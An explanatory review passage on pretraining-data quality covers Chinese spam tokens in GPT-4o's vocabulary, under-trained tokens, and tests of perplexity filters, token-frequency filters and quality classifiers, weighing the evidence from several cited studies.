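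They tested the method on mC4, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl. They built a tokenizer on a random sample of it, ran the detector over the vocabulary, and estimated each flagged token's frequency from its token ID. They estimated that polluted tokens made up 3.13% of the Chinese text. A direct count gave 2.14%, so the estimate was about 46% too high. The estimated breakdown by category was even less accurate.

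The team summarises this as 2 to 3% of Chinese content in open datasets, but mC4 is the only corpus whose existing Chinese text they measured. They inserted Chinese pages into the other four. The figure also refers to the volume of flagged phrases. Spam pages contain ordinary words too, so the share of pages containing spam could be considerably higher. But some flagged phrases, such as "watch online", also occur on legitimate pages.

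For GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, they started from token number 185,946, the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress. Three fragments of the name are also tokens, and the team judged that they occur only as parts of it. The curve implies that the name makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They then collected Common Crawl pages containing the name and measured how much of the text on those pages it accounts for. Their published result implies about 0.017%, or one part in 5,900. Dividing one by the other gives the share of Chinese text that comes from such pages:

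$$\frac{0.000085\%}{0.017\%} = 0.5\%$$

As a check, they mixed such pages into the Pile, a mostly English corpus, at 0.5% of the total and built a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o, and the fragments' numbers were also close to those in GPT-4o. Shares well above or below 0.5% gave different numbers.

This is an ingenious piece of detective work, but each step adds uncertainty:

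- **From number to frequency.** The curve gives a typical value for tokens with a given number, and OpenAI's mix of languages is unknown. When the team predicted frequencies in one corpus from the bounds fitted on another, at least 96% of tokens fell within the bounds for three corpora, but only 60 to 69% did for the fourth, Dolma. The same Chinese pages were in all four, which made the test easier.
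- **From the name to pages.** If the pages in OpenAI's sample repeated the name twice as often as the Common Crawl pages do, half as much text would have produced the same token. The check can't reveal such an error because it used Common Crawl pages too.
- **From Chinese text to all text.** The calculation gives a share of the Chinese text, while the check used 0.5% of the whole corpus. If Chinese made up a twentieth of OpenAI's sample, the calculated amount would be only 0.025% of the whole, far less than the team had to add to reproduce the token's number.
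- **From the tokenizer to the model.** Even a perfect estimate would describe only the sample behind the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues apply it to GPT-4o's pretraining data, which OpenAI may have filtered differently.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't verify the result without OpenAI's data, so the 0.5% is best treated as a rough sign that such pages were common in the tokenizer's sample.

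The paper also claims that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". This looks like a mistake, because the two tokens have nearly the same ID number and the curve therefore gives them nearly the same frequency. But the name takes up 15 bytes and the greeting 6, a ratio of 2.5, so the 2.6 seems to be a ratio of how much text the two strings fill rather than how often they occur.

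### What models do with these tokens

When people gave GPT-4o its own spam tokens, its answers were often unrelated to the question. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked it to translate some of the tokens into English, and it translated words that weren't in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues asked models to explain tokens and to repeat them exactly. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones, and repeated 96.0% of normal tokens but 54.2% of polluted ones. GPT-4.1 had similar trouble.

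GPT-4-turbo has an older vocabulary that splits the same phrases into smaller pieces. It repeated all of them and explained 72.2%, compared with 86.1% for normal tokens. The phrases are therefore somewhat harder to explain even when split, but most of GPT-4o's difficulty seems to come from receiving them as single tokens.

Land and Bartolo call such tokens under-trained. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, which training adjusts when the token occurs in the text. If a string is common in the tokenizer's sample but rare in the model's training data, training hardly changes its embedding. When a user types the string, the model receives numbers that carry little meaning and may answer as though the user had typed something else. The best-known example is a Reddit username that made ChatGPT give bizarre replies.

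Tokens can end up under-trained when a model trains on different data from its tokenizer, as two open models illustrate. GPT-NeoX and version 1.7 of OLMo use essentially the same tokenizer, built on the Pile. GPT-NeoX also trained on the Pile, while OLMo trained on different data. Land and Bartolo tested the 993 most suspicious tokens in each model and confirmed 10 as under-trained in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo.

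Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary in the models examined. Most are unrelated to spam. For instance, Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a misspelt form of "name" that the model treated sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

The problem persists in recent models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every token in ten models and found that 14.88% on average were faulty, including 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B. They counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, a much broader test than Land and Bartolo's. Splitting the same text into shorter tokens fixed 85.10% of the faulty ones. This supports the comparison with GPT-4-turbo, since only the tokenization changed.

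### Did the spam reach the models?

There are two possible explanations for the spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary. OpenAI may have built the tokenizer on badly cleaned text and then removed the spam before training the model, or the spam may have stayed in the training data as well. Land told MIT Technology Review that a mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the training data is easy to produce, because developers usually build the tokenizer early and keep improving their filters for months.

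The models could not explain or repeat about half of the polluted tokens, which suggests that the spam was removed before training, or at least that the tokens were rare in training. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, suggest the same. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analysed the model's output layer, which gives every token a score as the possible next one, and measured how strongly each token figures in that layer. The average value was 9.95. Reserved entries that stand for no text had values of about 0.63, and a dense cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery tokens had values of about 0.87. Such low values would be expected if the model rarely had to predict these tokens, although Miyashita did not check the measure against known token counts.

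Other evidence suggests that some of the phrases did reach training. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) examined the input embeddings of gpt-oss. About 936 tokens, mainly reserved entries and unused bytes, had very small embeddings and had probably never occurred in training, but some spam tokens had unusually large embeddings. A commenter warned that many things affect an embedding's size, so this evidence is only suggestive.

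Finke also asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss to translate 50 Chinese tokens, mostly spam, four times each. GPT-5 translated some of them correctly every time and failed completely on many others. The correct answers are stronger evidence about the training data than the failures, because a model receives a token's embedding and not its characters, so it could hardly translate a token that never occurred in training.

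The fact that models recognise spam phrases doesn't prove that spam pages got past the filters. The models tended to recognise the phrases that were more common on GitHub, which hosts some spam but also lists of words for moderators to block. A model could have learned a gambling phrase from one of those lists.

Some models have also produced the phrases unprompted. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1, a user of OpenAI's coding agent, reported them in messages and code. Others in the thread described the same fault in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, with one log from February 2026. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* reports it in GPT-5.4. The phrases mostly appeared where the model should have called an outside tool.

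These reports are some evidence that the spam wasn't completely removed from the training data. Training lowers the score of a token that is never the right answer, so a model should learn to avoid it. But the users' logs don't show why the model produced these tokens, and the behavior may have arisen in a later stage of training. OpenAI's support staff asked for examples in the thread but didn't give a cause.

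The evidence best fits a mixture of the two explanations, in which OpenAI's filters removed most of the spam before training but some phrases survived. If so, spam made up a smaller share of GPT-4o's training data than of the tokenizer's sample, and a smaller share than any estimate from token numbers would suggest.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Miyashita found words he considered too objectionable to print among the tokens that figure most strongly in several main directions of the output layer. The words appeared both before and after the training that turns the model into a chatbot, which suggests that they came from pretraining. He infers that such words were over-represented in the corpus. He doesn't list the words, so readers can't tell whether they came from spam.

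## Tests of perplexity filters: what they catch and what they miss

A released vocabulary gives only indirect evidence about filtering, because outsiders see what came out of the pipeline without knowing what went in. Researchers who run a filter themselves know both its input and its output. Many have tested perplexity filters, which drop documents that a reference language model predicts too poorly, or sometimes too well.

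### Two designs

The design that needs less computation uses an n-gram model, usually built with KenLM, a free software library that runs on ordinary processors. A 5-gram model records how often runs of up to five words occur in its training text, and predicts each word from the four before it. If it has no record of a run, it uses a shorter one and lowers the probability. Developers train the model on text they consider clean, typically Wikipedia, and drop the documents with the highest perplexity. They usually set no lower limit, since low perplexity means a document resembles the clean text.

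Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) used this design for Fanar, a group of Arabic and English models from Qatar, after rules and detectors for offensive text had let through advertisements and pages written for search engines. In *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*, they report scoring documents with a KenLM model trained on Wikipedia and removing the 5% with the highest perplexity from each dataset. Because the percentage is fixed, this method removes the same proportion of a clean dataset as of a dirty one.

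*BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes a corpus of machine-generated text in Indian languages, instead bases the threshold on clean text. Its developers scored a clean sample in each language and set the threshold at the 80th percentile, which rejects a fifth of that sample. After checking the results by hand, they raised the threshold for languages in which the filter was flagging good writing.

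The other design trains a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on a random sample of the corpus it will filter. A transformer can use everything earlier in the passage, not only the last four words. Because the sample isn't selected for quality, a document with low perplexity is easy to predict but not necessarily good. Developers therefore often remove documents at both ends of the perplexity range and keep those around the median.

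*When Less is More* (Marion et al., 2023) tested perplexity filtering on a sample of Common Crawl by training models on the documents with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The middle worked best, and a model trained on the middle half had about 1% lower perplexity on held-out web text than one trained on everything. The lowest-perplexity documents made poor training data regardless of the size of the reference model used to score them.

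*Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) showed that a reference model with only 125 million parameters could choose useful training data for a model with 3 billion. The best perplexity range to keep depended on the corpus. On Dolma, which is about four-fifths web text, keeping the middle half by perplexity worked best. It raised the larger model's average on 33 tasks from 19.2 to 19.79, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The best choice on the Pile, a collection of 22 mostly specialised sources, was the half with the highest perplexity, which raised the average from 18.63 to 20.67.

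A filter that keeps the most surprising half of a corpus will also keep any random strings in it, so the gain on the Pile can't have come from removing that kind of noise. Ankner and colleagues explain that an n-gram model trained on Wikipedia estimates whether a page resembles Wikipedia, while a transformer trained on the corpus itself estimates how difficult a page is. They also found that models trained on their filtered data did better on tasks but worse at predicting held-out text from the original corpus. The 1% improvement that Marion's team measured is therefore weak evidence of how useful their model was.

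Some developers combine the designs, filtering text with both very low and very high perplexity. *BERTIN* (de la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues, 2022) scored Spanish web pages with a 5-gram model of Wikipedia and sampled fewer pages from both ends of the range, because very low perplexity tended to mean short, repetitive text. Fanar's developers also cut low-perplexity documents for the last pass through their data, reasoning that these had become too easy to teach the model much. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on code completion, drops the lowest and highest 5% of examples, but from data used after pretraining.

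### Spam, repetition and rare kinds of text

A reference model's predictions are least reliable on text unlike its training data, which is a problem for a filter meant to detect strange text. Long random strings still score badly in nearly every case, but the filter can miss text that is unsuitable for training but has familiar parts. An n-gram model trained only on clean text has had no advertising to learn from, and most advertisements consist of ordinary phrases in polite, standard English. *Rethinking KenLM* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a page promoting online roulette that got past a KenLM model trained on scientific papers and textbooks.

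The advertisements in Fanar's web data may have passed the perplexity filter for the same reason. When Fanar's developers scored the pages for educational value, the lowest-scoring ones included advertisements and adult content that earlier filters had missed. The developers don't report how many advertisements the perplexity filter caught.

Repetition causes a different error, mainly in transformers. Suppose a transformer gives a sentence a perplexity of 50 the first time and only 1.1 each time it recurs, because it can predict the repeat from the earlier copy. Ten copies in a row then have a perplexity of about 1.6. A filter with only an upper limit would rate this page as much better than normal prose. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four words to predict the next one, so it would give the ten copies about the same perplexity as one.

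A lower limit on perplexity catches extreme cases, but many pipelines also have separate rules against repetition. The pipeline in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) runs these rules late because they take a lot of computation. The best-known set comes from Gopher, an early DeepMind language model. Its developers reasoned that "excessive repetition is often linked with uninformative content" (quoted by Mohri and colleagues). Marion's team had removed repetitive documents before testing perplexity, so the documents with the lowest perplexity were poor training data even without the most obvious repetition.

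Perplexity filters also discard good but unusual text. According to de la Rosa and colleagues, the developers of CCNet sorted documents into three equal groups by perplexity and deleted none of them, because some high-perplexity text might be useful for particular purposes. Developers who reuse the pipeline decide which groups to keep. *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024), on a Chinese language model, warns that a perplexity limit may remove exam papers and ancient literature. The model's developers filtered for quality with a classifier trained on 60,000 hand-labelled samples.

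Perplexity filters can also remove valuable text because it is too predictable. In the filtered Pile, the shares of medical papers, physics and mathematics papers, and computer code each fell to a third or less of their original values. That filter kept the high-perplexity half, so most of what it removed from these sources must have been relatively easy to predict. The larger model's score on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and simple algorithms, fell from 4.88 to 2.91 even though its overall average rose.

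### Counting tokens instead of predicting them

In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, a Yonsei University paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that most of what a perplexity filter does can be done without a language model. They are promoting their own method, which may bias their comparisons, but their paper is also one of the closest examinations of what perplexity filters flag.

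They start from the perplexity formula given earlier, here in logarithms, where *x*ᵢ is one of the text's *n* tokens and *x*₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it:

$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Bayes' rule splits each probability into parts:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{p(x_{<i} \mid x_i)\; p(x_i)}{p(x_{<i})}$$

The prior, *p*(*x*ᵢ), is how common the token is in general. The likelihood, *p*(*x*₍<ᵢ₎ | *x*ᵢ), reflects how well the token fits the text before it. Counting how often each token occurs in the corpus is enough to estimate the prior, but the likelihood requires a language model.

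The paper leaves out the denominator, which matters when a filter compares two documents because their preceding texts differ. The omission is harmless when a model compares candidates for the next token, since they all share the same preceding text. The split is therefore better understood as a motivation for the method than as a proof that it approximates perplexity.

The method itself is simple. For each document, the filter computes two numbers:

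$$\mu = \text{mean of } \log p(x_i), \qquad \sigma = \text{standard deviation of } p(x_i)$$

It then finds the median of each number across the corpus and discards the documents farthest from either median.

This works because well-formed text mixes very common grammatical words, such as "the" and "to", with much rarer words that carry the subject matter, in fairly stable proportions. In the brake guide from earlier, "the" and "to" appear every few words among rarer ones like "caliper", but a bare list of bicycle parts has almost no grammatical words. The very common tokens account for most of the standard deviation, so it drops sharply without them.

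When Seo and colleagues looked at the most extreme documents in Dolma, they found that each measure flagged a different kind of text:

- An unusually high mean went with pages made up mostly of line breaks or spaces, which are among the commonest tokens.
- An unusually low mean went with special characters and languages other than English.
- An unusual standard deviation often went with ordinary words in no sentence structure, such as lists of nouns.
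- Extreme perplexity, where neither of the other measures was extreme, went with text that looked well formed but made little sense on a closer reading.

Dolma's developers had already applied heuristic rules, language identification and deduplication, so some fairly crude noise had survived all of these.

The last item in the list is a point in favour of perplexity. Token counts can't detect fluent nonsense if its mix of words is normal, as the paper acknowledges. They also can't detect scrambled word order, since shuffling leaves the counts unchanged.

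The team also measured how far the methods agree by taking a random sample of 600,000 documents from Dolma and discarding the most extreme 10% by each measure. Filtering by the mean removed nearly half of the documents that filtering by perplexity removed, and filtering by the standard deviation removed fewer of them. Two unrelated measures would agree on about a tenth, so the mean and perplexity are clearly related. But the mean is only a loose approximation of perplexity, because filtering by it kept more than half of the documents that the perplexity filter removed.

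### Did counting work better?

The team compared the filters in training by using each one to select 3 billion tokens from about 6 billion tokens of Dolma, then training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table gives scores on 20 benchmarks, where 0 again means random guessing. "No further filtering" means a random half of Dolma.

| Type of task | No further filtering | Perplexity filter | Token-frequency filter |
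|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 5.52 | 9.98 | 9.53 |
| Common sense | 0.44 | 11.91 | 11.27 |
| Language understanding | 6.14 | 7.34 | 10.31 |
| Symbolic problems | 13.22 | 7.91 | 11.13 |
| Reading comprehension | 3.59 | 3.96 | 3.79 |
| **Average** | **5.78** | **8.22** | **9.20** |

The perplexity filter scored slightly higher on three of the five task types, but the token-frequency filter had the higher average because of its large leads in language understanding and symbolic problems. Both filters did worse on symbolic problems than no further filtering, probably because they removed some of the code and mathematics. All the scores are low, as expected from models this small after so little training. The token-frequency filter also had the higher average with a 137-million-parameter model, in longer runs with models of up to 3 billion parameters, and on a corpus of computer code.

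The comparison was fair in that the team kept half of the data, the share that Ankner's team had found best for perplexity. But it may have put perplexity at a disadvantage, because the team trained its reference model on a subset of 3 billion tokens, whereas Ankner's team trained theirs for 26 billion. Filtering with a better-trained reference model might have yielded better data.

The token-frequency filter is much faster than the perplexity filter, but the paper exaggerates the difference. The perplexity filter took 216 GPU hours and the token-frequency filter took 0.25 hours, which is a ratio of 864, not the "more than 1,000" that the paper reports. More importantly, the 216 hours are the combined time of eight GPUs, which would have finished in about 27 hours. The token-frequency filter was therefore about 108 times as fast in elapsed time, although it also ran on cheaper processors.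 Training the reference model took 160 of the 216 GPU hours, and a developer who already had a suitable model could skip that step.

The experiment also didn't test a KenLM n-gram model, the obvious alternative that needs less compute. Kim and colleagues used one to score 211 million web documents in 37 minutes on a single machine with 128 processor cores. The compute that transformers need is a strong argument against filtering with them, but it doesn't apply to the n-gram filters that many pipelines already use.

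The token-frequency filter also has difficulty with rare kinds of text. In one experiment, the team added Chinese text to an English corpus. When the Chinese text was 1% of the size of the English, the filter treated nearly all of it as noise. Above 20%, it flagged Chinese documents about as often as chance would predict. The team considers this an advantage, because a model can't learn Chinese from a handful of pages. But it means that the filter's results depend on what else is in the corpus, so a well-written page in a rare language can count as noise in one corpus and as good text in another.

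They also checked whether technical vocabulary would get an English page discarded. They inserted invented rare terms into 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, each with perplexity near the median. With seven terms per passage, 98% stayed within the accepted range, and with nine, 67% did. This is reassuring for technical writing, although passages that start near the median can change the most before they leave the range. It also means that a little strange text in otherwise normal writing hardly changes the score.

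### Adding a model of bad text

If a model trained on clean text can't recognise advertisements, a developer can train another one on advertisements. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to adult content. They trained a KenLM model only on adult web pages, so that low perplexity suggested adult content. On a labelled test set, the model reached an F1 score of 94 to 99%, depending on the threshold. It flagged about 0.5 to 1% of a gigabyte of web text, which is plausible. Two classifiers they had trained on abusive tweets flagged about three-quarters of the same text, a share they call unrealistic.

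However, the test was easier than the real task. Its harmless examples came from sources such as Wikipedia, e-mails and video subtitles, while its adult examples came from web pages, so a model could have done well partly by recognising web pages. Even so, the pipeline behind most of the web text for Salamandra, a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, computes a similar score for harmful content, according to *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025).

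Kim's team extended the approach to spam and combined it with a conventional filter. Their "Good KenLM" learned from scientific papers and textbook-style writing, and their "Bad KenLM" from a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages. They describe this as the first study to train KenLM on noisy, low-quality text, apparently unaware of the earlier work on adult pages. The two models' perplexities are on different scales, so the team converted each into a standard score *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below that model's average. They then subtracted one from the other:

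$$\text{score} = 0.7\,z_{\text{good}} - 0.3\,z_{\text{bad}}$$

A page gets a low score, and is more likely to stay in the corpus, if the Good model predicts its text well and the Bad model doesn't. The roulette page fails because the Bad model was trained on similar advertisements.

The team had no web pages labelled as spam, so they used the educational scores from FineWeb-Edu as a stand-in for quality. They kept the best-scoring 30% of documents under each method and measured what share of the highly educational pages remained. A KenLM model trained on Wikipedia kept 55% of them, and the Good model kept 71%. A fastText classifier trained on the same good and bad text kept 75%, and the two KenLM models together kept 82%. The Bad model alone kept 34%, barely more than the 30% that random selection would keep. Adding the second model raised the processing time for the 211 million documents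 from 37 to 65 minutes and the estimated cost from $1.42 to $2.50.

The method is worth trying at that price, but the "recall" that the paper reports is the share of educational pages the filter kept, not the share of spam it caught. The only direct evidence about spam is the roulette page. The test also favors a model trained on papers and textbooks, because it rewards educational writing. The team couldn't afford to train a language model on the filtered text, so nobody knows whether the difference between 71% and 82% would produce a better model.

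Unexpectedly, using hate speech and other toxic text instead of tweets as the bad examples lowered the average share of educational pages kept from 89% to 84%. The authors suggest that heavily offensive text is too unlike ordinary web pages to be a useful contrast. However, a filter that learns from tweets may also penalise informal writing of any quality. In the paper's examples, the filter removed a harmless, chatty anecdote about a child as well as the roulette page.

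### Noise that nobody wrote for a filter

Almost all the noise in these experiments was already on the web, and the people who wrote it had no reason to care about training filters. Apart from the test on adult pages, the studies measured benchmark scores, agreement between filters or the number of educational pages kept. None of them reports what share of spam or deliberately altered text passed the filters.

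The spam messages in Kim's study are probably the closest thing to text written to get past a filter, though they target e-mail filters. The team trained the Bad model on these messages and did not report how many of them it would catch. None of the studies tested pages like those protected by ShieldFont, in which decoy words fit the grammar but not the meaning. A perplexity filter might detect some of the decoys, since a knight riding an "engine" into battle is a surprising phrase, but without measurements it is hard to say how many pages it would reject as a result.

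## Tests of quality classifiers: resemblance to good text is not quality

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is, while a quality classifier measures how closely it resembles a set of good examples. Resemblance is a proxy for quality that is easier to measure. The two often go together, since people who understand bicycle brakes tend to write clear guides to them. But a classifier receives only the text. If the good examples have short definitions, numbered steps and a neutral tone, a brake guide with those features will get a higher score whether or not its advice works.

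The scores do carry information. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained one model on pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5 and another on pages it had scored 0 or 1. The first model averaged 11.82 across 12 benchmarks and the second 8.83. The benchmark gap can't show how much of a score comes from a page's content and how much from its style.

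### An early warning

Developers once widely assumed that the more web text they discarded, the better the rest would be. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested this with a fastText classifier of the kind used to filter GPT-3's training data. Its examples of good text came from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gao filtered Common Crawl at six levels of strictness, discarding from 41% to 93% of documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each level. Because the amounts were equal, a shortage of data can't explain the differences between the models.

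In Gao's tests, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, the most heavily filtered data did not give the best model. GPT-3's developers discarded about 98.7% of their crawl, more than Gao's strictest filter removed.

Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people select hard for it. A lenient filter removes the lowest-scoring pages, most of which are bad, but as the filter gets stricter, the pages that remain are increasingly those that superficially resemble the good examples. To check this, Gao trained a second classifier to recognise text resembling books. The share of such text stayed roughly constant until the filter had discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. Books and medical abstracts aren't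 junk, so the filter was selecting for something other than quality.

The turning point depends on the classifier, the examples and the task, as Gao acknowledges, and later classifiers have often withstood much stricter filtering.

### Rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, ACL 2026) is the most direct test of whether quality classifiers measure style or substance. The researchers had a large language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two that Nvidia released alongside Nemotron-CC.

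| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Low-scoring pages that passed once restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column counts pages that originally scored 2 or below and reached the usual threshold of 3 after the rewrite. According to the paper's abstract, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would reverse its decision on about 7% of documents, but the body gives 6% for that classifier and 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral. The body is more likely to be right because it compares all three classifiers in one passage. The preprint by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz has the same mismatch.

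Six per cent is large relative to the roughly 9% of FineWeb's tokens that FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps. If every page on the web were restyled this way, the filtered corpus would grow by very roughly two-thirds. At the stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still let in about 1% of the restyled pages, and on this measure it did worst of the three. In a second test, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area.

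The experiment shows that presentation affects the score, but not that Wikipedia's style accounts for the whole effect. The researchers didn't test a rewrite in another style, and any competent rewrite would fix grammar and remove clutter. All three classifiers also use the same embedding model, which takes in at most 512 tokens, so a page that takes several paragraphs to reach its subject may score higher just because the rewrite has a tighter opening. The researchers warn that automatic rewriting introduces some errors and that their figures are approximate.

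Real Wikipedia articles don't score especially well either. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on synthetic training data, reports FineWeb-Edu classifier scores for 100 English documents from each of several corpora. The mean was 1.21 for FineWeb, close to the Warsaw figure, and 1.64 for a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The restyled pages, at 1.49, had made up most of the difference, but even the Wikipedia mean is far below the threshold of 3. The classifier evidently responds to more than an encyclopaedic tone.

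Part of the problem may lie with the language model whose ratings the classifier was trained to reproduce. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 documents by the same criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is closely related to the model that rated FineWeb-Edu's examples.

That figure shouldn't be applied to web pages in general, because the researchers chose documents whose classifier scores had changed most between the two versions, then balanced the sample so that every LLM score was equally common. High scores are rare on the web, so a balanced sample has unusually many of them. Some will be too high by chance, and a second judge of any kind would score those documents lower. Part of the 0.77 points probably comes from this selection.

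Quality classifiers are rarely compared with human judgment, and they did poorly in another such comparison. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes building an Arabic language model, reports a test of three fastText classifiers on pages that people had labelled. On one subset, two of the classifiers had high accuracy but an F1 score of zero, because neither correctly identified a single good page. When most pages in a test are bad, a classifier can have high accuracy by rejecting everything.

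### Is the restyled text better training data?

The 5 to 7% in the Warsaw study may not be mistakes. Developers rewrite web pages, often in the style of Wikipedia, because models learn more from the result. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likens this rewriting to aggressive filtering. If a rewrite does make a page more useful for training, the classifier is right to score it higher.

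Niklaus and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained a model on half original text from high-scoring FineWeb pages and half Wikipedia-style rewrites of those pages. It averaged 13.14, compared with 11.82 for a model trained on the original pages alone. This isn't quite the relevant case, though, because those pages had already passed the filter, while the pages at issue in Warsaw had failed it.

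For low-scoring pages, Niklaus and colleagues tested rewrites in the form of tutorials. The result depended heavily on what else was in the training data:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-scoring pages, unchanged | 8.83 |
| Rewritten low-scoring pages with unchanged low-scoring pages | 9.63 |
| High-scoring pages, unchanged | 11.82 |
| Rewritten low-scoring pages with unchanged high-scoring pages | 12.99 |
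| Rewritten high-scoring pages with unchanged high-scoring pages | 14.30 |

Rewritten poor pages were a useful addition to good ones, which supports the reply. But they helped less than rewritten good pages, so rewriting had not removed the original difference in quality. Other studies also found better results from rewriting good sources, though the size of the difference varied. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports an average score of 49.2% with rewrites of good sources and 48.6% with rewrites of poor ones, with the same good web text added to both. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese, found that rewriting added 3.4 points to a 7-billion-parameter model's score when the sources were good and only 0.5 when they were poor. The pattern was weaker and less consistent in a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

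A high score also doesn't guarantee good training data. In *It's All Training*, SYNTH, a machine-generated corpus, had the highest mean score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, at 2.23. But when Niklaus and colleagues trained a model on SYNTH, possibly an earlier version, the model averaged 10.03, well below the 11.82 for high-scoring FineWeb pages.

So the reply is partly right. Many of the pages that crossed the threshold in the Warsaw study would probably have made acceptable training text, at least in a corpus of mostly good pages, though nobody has trained a model on them to check. The reply is weakest for pages whose content is the problem. Rewriting a casino's page as an encyclopaedia entry doesn't make it worth learning from, and a false claim stays false in any style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious publishers could exploit the weakness, but they restyled ordinary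 web pages, so their figures don't show how often spam or propaganda would get through.

### What the score measures

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows that quality classifiers do not find more text like the good examples, although developers often describe them that way. The paper, from Apple and the University of Oxford, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML.

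They built classifiers from several sets of good examples, including the combination of instructions and Reddit explanations that DCLM uses. They used each classifier to keep smaller and smaller shares of a web corpus, always leaving enough text to train a 350-million-parameter model without repetition. They then measured the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier half of the school science questions, and how well it predicted the good examples.

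Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, though the strictest filters built on mathematical text did worse. If the filter worked by finding text like the good examples, the model should also have become better at predicting those examples. With most sets of examples, it improved only up to a point and then got worse. With two of them, a model trained on strictly filtered text was worse at predicting the good examples than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

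The explanation lies in what a classifier learns when its task is to tell two sets of documents apart. An ideal classifier gives a document *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where *p*₍good₎ is how common such a document is among the good examples and *p*₍web₎ is how common it is on the web. Suppose that news reports make up 2% of the good examples and 2% of the web, while worked exercises make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. A news report then scores 0.5 and a worked exercise about 0.91, even though news reports are twice as common among the good examples. A document gets a high score for being unlike the ordinary web as well as for being like the good set.

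So the classifier in effect filters the good examples too. Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one set of good examples into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The highest-scoring group was also the closest to the benchmark questions, which explains the rise in accuracy.

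The team compared this with importance sampling, which does try to reproduce the mix of documents in the good set. Models trained on the resulting data predicted the good examples better but scored lower on benchmarks, unless the benchmark itself served as the good set.

In another experiment, a model trained on the output of a second round of filtering reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained directly on the "high-quality" set. That set was the top 20% of the web corpus, chosen by an earlier classifier, so the result shows that a second, stricter filter improved on the first, not that filtered web text can beat hand-picked text.

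They also proposed a test of whether a filter's scores track quality in a deeper sense. By their definition, a clean dataset is better than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean data predicts the dirty data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data does:

$$L(\theta_{\text{clean}}, D_{\text{dirty}}) \le L(\theta_{\text{dirty}}, D_{\text{dirty}})$$

Here *L* is the prediction error, *θ* is the trained model and *D* is the test data. This order mostly held when the researchers made data dirtier by scrambling the words of more documents. Models trained on cleaner mixtures usually did better even on the dirtier ones, except when the training data contained no scrambled documents. Datasets ranked by classifier score showed no such order. The researchers conclude that the scores reflect style and subject more than the kind of quality that scrambling destroys.

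Classifiers are still useful. On this account, they work mainly by removing text that is common on the web and rare among the good examples, which includes most spam. They therefore offer little protection against bad text that looks unlike the rest of the web.

### Exam questions near the top

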